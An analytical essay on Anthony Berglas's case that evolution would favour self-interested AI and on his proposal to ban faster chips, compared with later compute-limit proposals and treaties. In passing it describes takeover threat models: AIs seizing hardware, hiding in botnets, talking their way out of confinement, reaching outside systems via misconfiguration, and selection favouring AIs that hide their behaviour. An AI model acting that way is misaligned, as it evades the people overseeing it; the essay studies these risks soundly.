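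People's reactions also affect which AIs survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth, and accounts for the fact that AIs with the same weights can all fail at once. Suppose that grabbing hardware triples a family of AIs in 90% of periods, but in the other 10% people shut down every copy. The family grows by an average factor of 2.7 each period, faster than a cautious family that always doubles. Yet its chance of lasting fifty periods is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. As long as people can still shut machines down, selection may favour AIs that behave well or that hide what they are doing.

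The 2026 LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* comes closest to Berglas's conclusion, though its author credits the philosopher Nick Land. The author grants that a brilliant AI could be devoted to making paperclips, but argues that it would lose to machines that value intelligence itself. One reason is that a paperclip is a rough human concept, so the AI would have to keep working out what counted as one as its understanding of physics changed. Rivals without such a goal would not have to do this.

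This would explain the handicap that Berglas assumed, but nobody has measured how large it is. The author also predicts that the winner will be a machine that pursues intelligence, whereas Berglas predicts one that pursues its own existence. A commenter objected that ants do very well without being clever, and that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author admits that the main question is whether one machine could win early and lock in a stupid goal before selection had time to act. Even then, the author thinks the machine would have to keep thinking hard to hold its position, repair itself and police its descendants.

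## His proposal to ban faster chips, and his later change of mind

Berglas gives a good account of the case for letting machines replace people, much as people replaced other apes. He calls it the next step in evolution, and he expects modern man to destroy the earth within a few centuries anyway, while a machine might last for millennia. He adds, as part of this case, that love is an illusion and all our endeavours are futile in the end. He then writes "All very clever," and answers that his love for his daughters is real to him, even if evolution produced it.

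The philosopher Eric Dietrich and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis were more willing to accept human extinction. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Dietrich argued that people often harm other species and have evolved to hurt each other, so their extinction would not matter as long as the machines kept only humanity's good side. De Garis suggested that the inhabitants of one planet matter little in a galaxy of hundreds of billions of stars, and that machines more intelligent than us would be an improvement.

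Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this confuses intelligence with value. Following Bostrom, they point out that very intelligent machines might not be conscious or have any use for humour, love, art or friendship, so a world full of them could contain little worth having. They accept that humanity could be a lot better, but don't see why people alive today should have to die for it.

Berglas could have given the same reply, since he had just argued that a machine would not need love. If he was right, natural selection would not preserve humanity's good side, and Dietrich's condition would not be met. Instead he answers as a father. This won't persuade anyone who sincerely takes the galaxy's point of view, but a law against fast chips needs the support of ordinary voters, and most of them have someone they don't want to lose.

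### The remedies he rejected

Berglas thinks the makers of an intelligent machine may not have the power to switch it off, and recalls that some of the developers of the atomic bomb tried to stop it and failed. Politicians already relied on software to run their campaigns, and he asks who would really be in control if that software were intelligent. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people might come to depend on a machine so heavily that nobody could reset it, in which case it would not need to hide in a botnet.

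Berglas expected a machine in a locked room to persuade people to let it out. Most of the writers Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed agreed that confinement might hold weaker machines for a while but would be useless against a superintelligence. A perfectly sealed room would also prevent people from observing or using the machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy still want cheap, ready-made confinement software, because the first AGI might not be clever enough to escape. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had reached real outside systems through a misconfiguration, so they did not need the persuasion Berglas had imagined.

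His point about other, less careful teams is harder to answer, since even a perfect room would not confine the machines those teams build. An unconfined machine would also be more useful to its makers, so every team would have a reason to loosen the restrictions.

Yudkowsky meant Friendly AI to deal with those other teams. If the first AI were friendly, its head start in reprogramming itself might let it prevent anyone from building an unfriendly one. Berglas calls this wishful thinking because "the force of evolution is just too strong". But in Yudkowsky's plan the first AI would have no competitors, and Berglas later admitted that selection would not apply to such a machine. His better objection, which he mentions almost in passing, is that people would have no idea what such a machine was thinking. They would therefore struggle to check that it was friendly. He doesn't oppose the research,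 and says that limiting hardware would give it more time.

In Armstrong's chain, people would control only the first AI, one not much cleverer than themselves, and every later AI would have a supervisor nearly clever enough to understand it. Berglas very much doubts that any machine could keep a cleverer one under control, "let alone in a chain". He is too quick to doubt that a single link could hold, since plenty of engineers work for managers less clever than they are. But he is right to worry about the length of the chain. If each link has an independent 99% chance of holding, a chain of ten has about a 90% chance and a chain of fifty only about 60%.

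He does see some hope in patent lawyers, who might sue so many AI developers that the whole business became uneconomical.

### Starving the machine of chips

Berglas wants governments to make it illegal to build faster chips, because he thinks chips are easier to control than knowledge. He argues that nobody can stop knowledge from spreading, and that once AI gets close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish developing it. Chips can't be made in a garage because they require ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams of specialists.

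Berglas cites nuclear fuel as a precedent for the ban. He writes that an atomic bomb is relatively easy to make once you have enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but that the fuel is very hard to make, and "that is why we are alive today". He argues that people would reject even a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, because nobody wants plutonium scattered throughout society, and he hopes they will come to see fast computers the same way.

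The comparison is weak because physicists can calculate how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody can calculate how much computing power makes a dangerous AI. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* observes that people can use uranium safely because of the field of nuclear criticality safety, and that AI has no equivalent. It says that a single Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, is almost certainly safe and that the ten largest supercomputers almost certainly are not. The safety of the many computers in between is uncertain.

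Fast chips, unlike plutonium, were also already in people's homes. Berglas saw this problem, and would ideally destroy existing processors as well as limit new ones. He suggests that a 10 MHz processor with 1 MB of memory would be enough for virtually all our most useful applications. That is about the power of a desktop in 1990, and a thousand times less than the computers of his day. He asks whether "video games with very sexy graphics" are worth the annihilation of humanity, and looks forward to programmers having to write smaller, cleaner programs. But people would lose more than games, since a single photograph from a modern phone often takes up more than 1 MB.

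By his estimate that 10,000 desktops would match a brain, a ban on faster chips alone would have come too late. The world had roughly a billion personal computers in 2008, enough to match 100,000 brains, and under the ban factories could have kept making more computers of the same speed. Destroying the existing computers and using machines a thousand times weaker would have helped more. It would then take 10 million machines to match a brain, so a billion would still match 100 brains, though slow connections would waste much of that power.

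Berglas also believed that AI was held back by software, and rarely by hardware. If so, programmers could have kept looking for the right program on the computers they had. The ban would have helped only once they found it, and only if it needed more power than those computers could supply. He expected AI to come from a short program and a few clever insights, which is the kind of AI that a chip ban is worst at stopping.

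Gwern Branwen examines this more carefully in *Slowing Moore's Law*, where he considers regulating chip factories mainly as a way to delay brain emulation (copying a human brain into software). Emulation needs enormous computing power, but an AGI written from scratch might need much less. Slower hardware would therefore make it more likely that the AGI came first, which Berglas would have thought a terrible result.

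Branwen came across Berglas's proposal only after writing his own essay, so they found the same weak point independently. Branwen has much better evidence for it. Twenty companies could make chips with the older 130-nanometre process, but only five could make them at 22 or 20 nanometres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning a factory that would cost over $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars.

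### The survey and the footnote

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss Berglas in their survey under "Relinquish technology", just after the proposals to outlaw AGI. They write that he suggests stopping AGI research as well as outlawing more powerful hardware. This isn't quite right, since he proposed banning faster chips because he thought stopping the research was hopeless.

Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider relinquishment viable. They argue that nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and they see no theoretical reason to think anybody will. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Branwen uses the same two cases to show that even a dramatic technology can decline if the political will is there. Berglas hoped only for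 a delay of decades or centuries, so a pause as long as Japan's would have suited him.

More seriously, Japan could act alone, whereas a chip ban would need countries to cooperate. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a single country's refusal might lead to catastrophe, and that limits in one country might encourage others to hurry. They raise the same objection to regulation but generally support it, because an AGI arms race seems to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They don't explain why a limit on chips could not count as regulation.

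Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote that Berglas later told them he no longer believed it was possible to "effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI from being created".

The journal accepted Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey in November 2014, so Berglas changed his mind less than three years after Draft 9. He may have done so sooner, because they had published a first version of the survey in July 2013. Branwen quotes the footnote with a comma that is missing from the journal version, so he may have copied it from the first version. If he did, Berglas gave up his proposal within eighteen months of Draft 9, but a single comma is weak evidence. The 2017 book chapter repeats the footnote and adds nothing.

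Sotala and Yampolskiy do not give his reasons for changing his mind. Draft 9 already contained two good ones: the world had nearly enough hardware, and nobody could stop the spread of software. He gave up the ban but still believed in the danger, and was still warning about it on LessWrong in 2014. His notice at the top of Draft 9 directs readers to the book's website without mentioning his change of mind, so anyone who reads the essay today will probably think he still wants the ban.

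### Present proposals to limit computing power

Other people have since proposed much the same thing. The closest proposal is from the AI researcher David Krueger, who argues in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) that governments should get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He does not mention Berglas, and says he realized only in 2023 that this was an option. He points out that TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and that data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. He says governments could buy the chips back from their owners. Krueger would undo about a decade of progress in AI hardware, while Berglas wanted to go back more than two decades. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI itself.

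The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, would leave the chips in place and monitor them. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

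At about 10^15 operations a second each, 16 hidden H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. But algorithms keep improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, the same chips would need one twenty-seventh as many operations to reach the same level of ability, which would take them about four weeks.

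They would therefore also restrict research, which Berglas had compared to putting the apple back on the tree. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, and governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a new kind of AI needing little computing power could defeat the agreement.

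Some people think AGI could already run on a home computer. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* collects several estimates of the hardware needed. The AI researcher Steve Byrnes thinks one high-end graphics card and 16 GiB of memory would probably be enough, and Yudkowsky has suggested a home computer from 1995. To be sure of preventing AGI, the paper would limit computers to 1985 hardware. Berglas's 1990 machine is weaker than Yudkowsky's but stronger than that limit would allow.

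Cogliati (2025) puts the safe limit for consumers at 512 KiB of memory and 10 million arithmetic operations a second, with floppy disks for storage. Berglas's machine has about twice that much memory. People with a licence could have 1 GiB and a billion operations a second, provided they did no AI research. These figures depend on guesses about how small an intelligent program could be, much like the guess Berglas made from DNA. For comparison, 16 GiB is over 30,000 times as much as 512 KiB. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* says its author would gladly swap a computer with 24 GB of memory for one with 512 KB if that ended the risk from uncontrolled AGI and nuclear bombs.

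A hardware limit set at the wrong level might do harm. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a 2026 post, argues that an ethical AGI probably needs more hardware than an unethical one, because removing the parts that work out whom it might hurt would let it run on less. A limit between the two requirements would allow only an unethical AGI. But the post's author accepts that a lower limit also makes it less likely that anyone builds an AGI at all. Suppose that under a generous limit there is an 80% chance of AGI, and one AGI in ten is ethical. The chance of an unethical AGI is then 72%. If a stricter limit cuts the chance of AGI to 20%, the world is much safer even if any AGI would be unethical. One commenter replied that a randomly built superintelligence would almost never be ethical anyway, so the gap hardly matters. Berglas, who thought friendliness was wishful thinking, would probably have agreed.

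Any of these limits would need enforcing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so AI rules would mostly hold back the United States. Scher and colleagues also assume that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips, so they want inspectors to have physical access. The comparison with trade is imperfect, because a country can gain by cheating on a trade agreement, while a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would gain nothing by building it in secret. But Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

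Many critics fear what governments would do with such powers. The blogger Scott Alexander answers them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a defence of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections, and eventually either country could halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares this to American rules for Xanax, which create a lot of paperwork for doctors and pharmacists but have not produced a police state. He admits that Plan A would restrict freedom, because it would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, but this is a good answer only for someone who already expects a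 superintelligence that people can control.

Alexander's comparison works because an H100 costs about $40,000 and hardly anyone has one at home. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could gather that many in secret. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the share needed for a model of the same ability would fall below 0.4% in three years. Governments would then have to restrict research or start controlling home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Berglas thought the research was unstoppable, so his plan would have required officials to collect almost every computer in the world.
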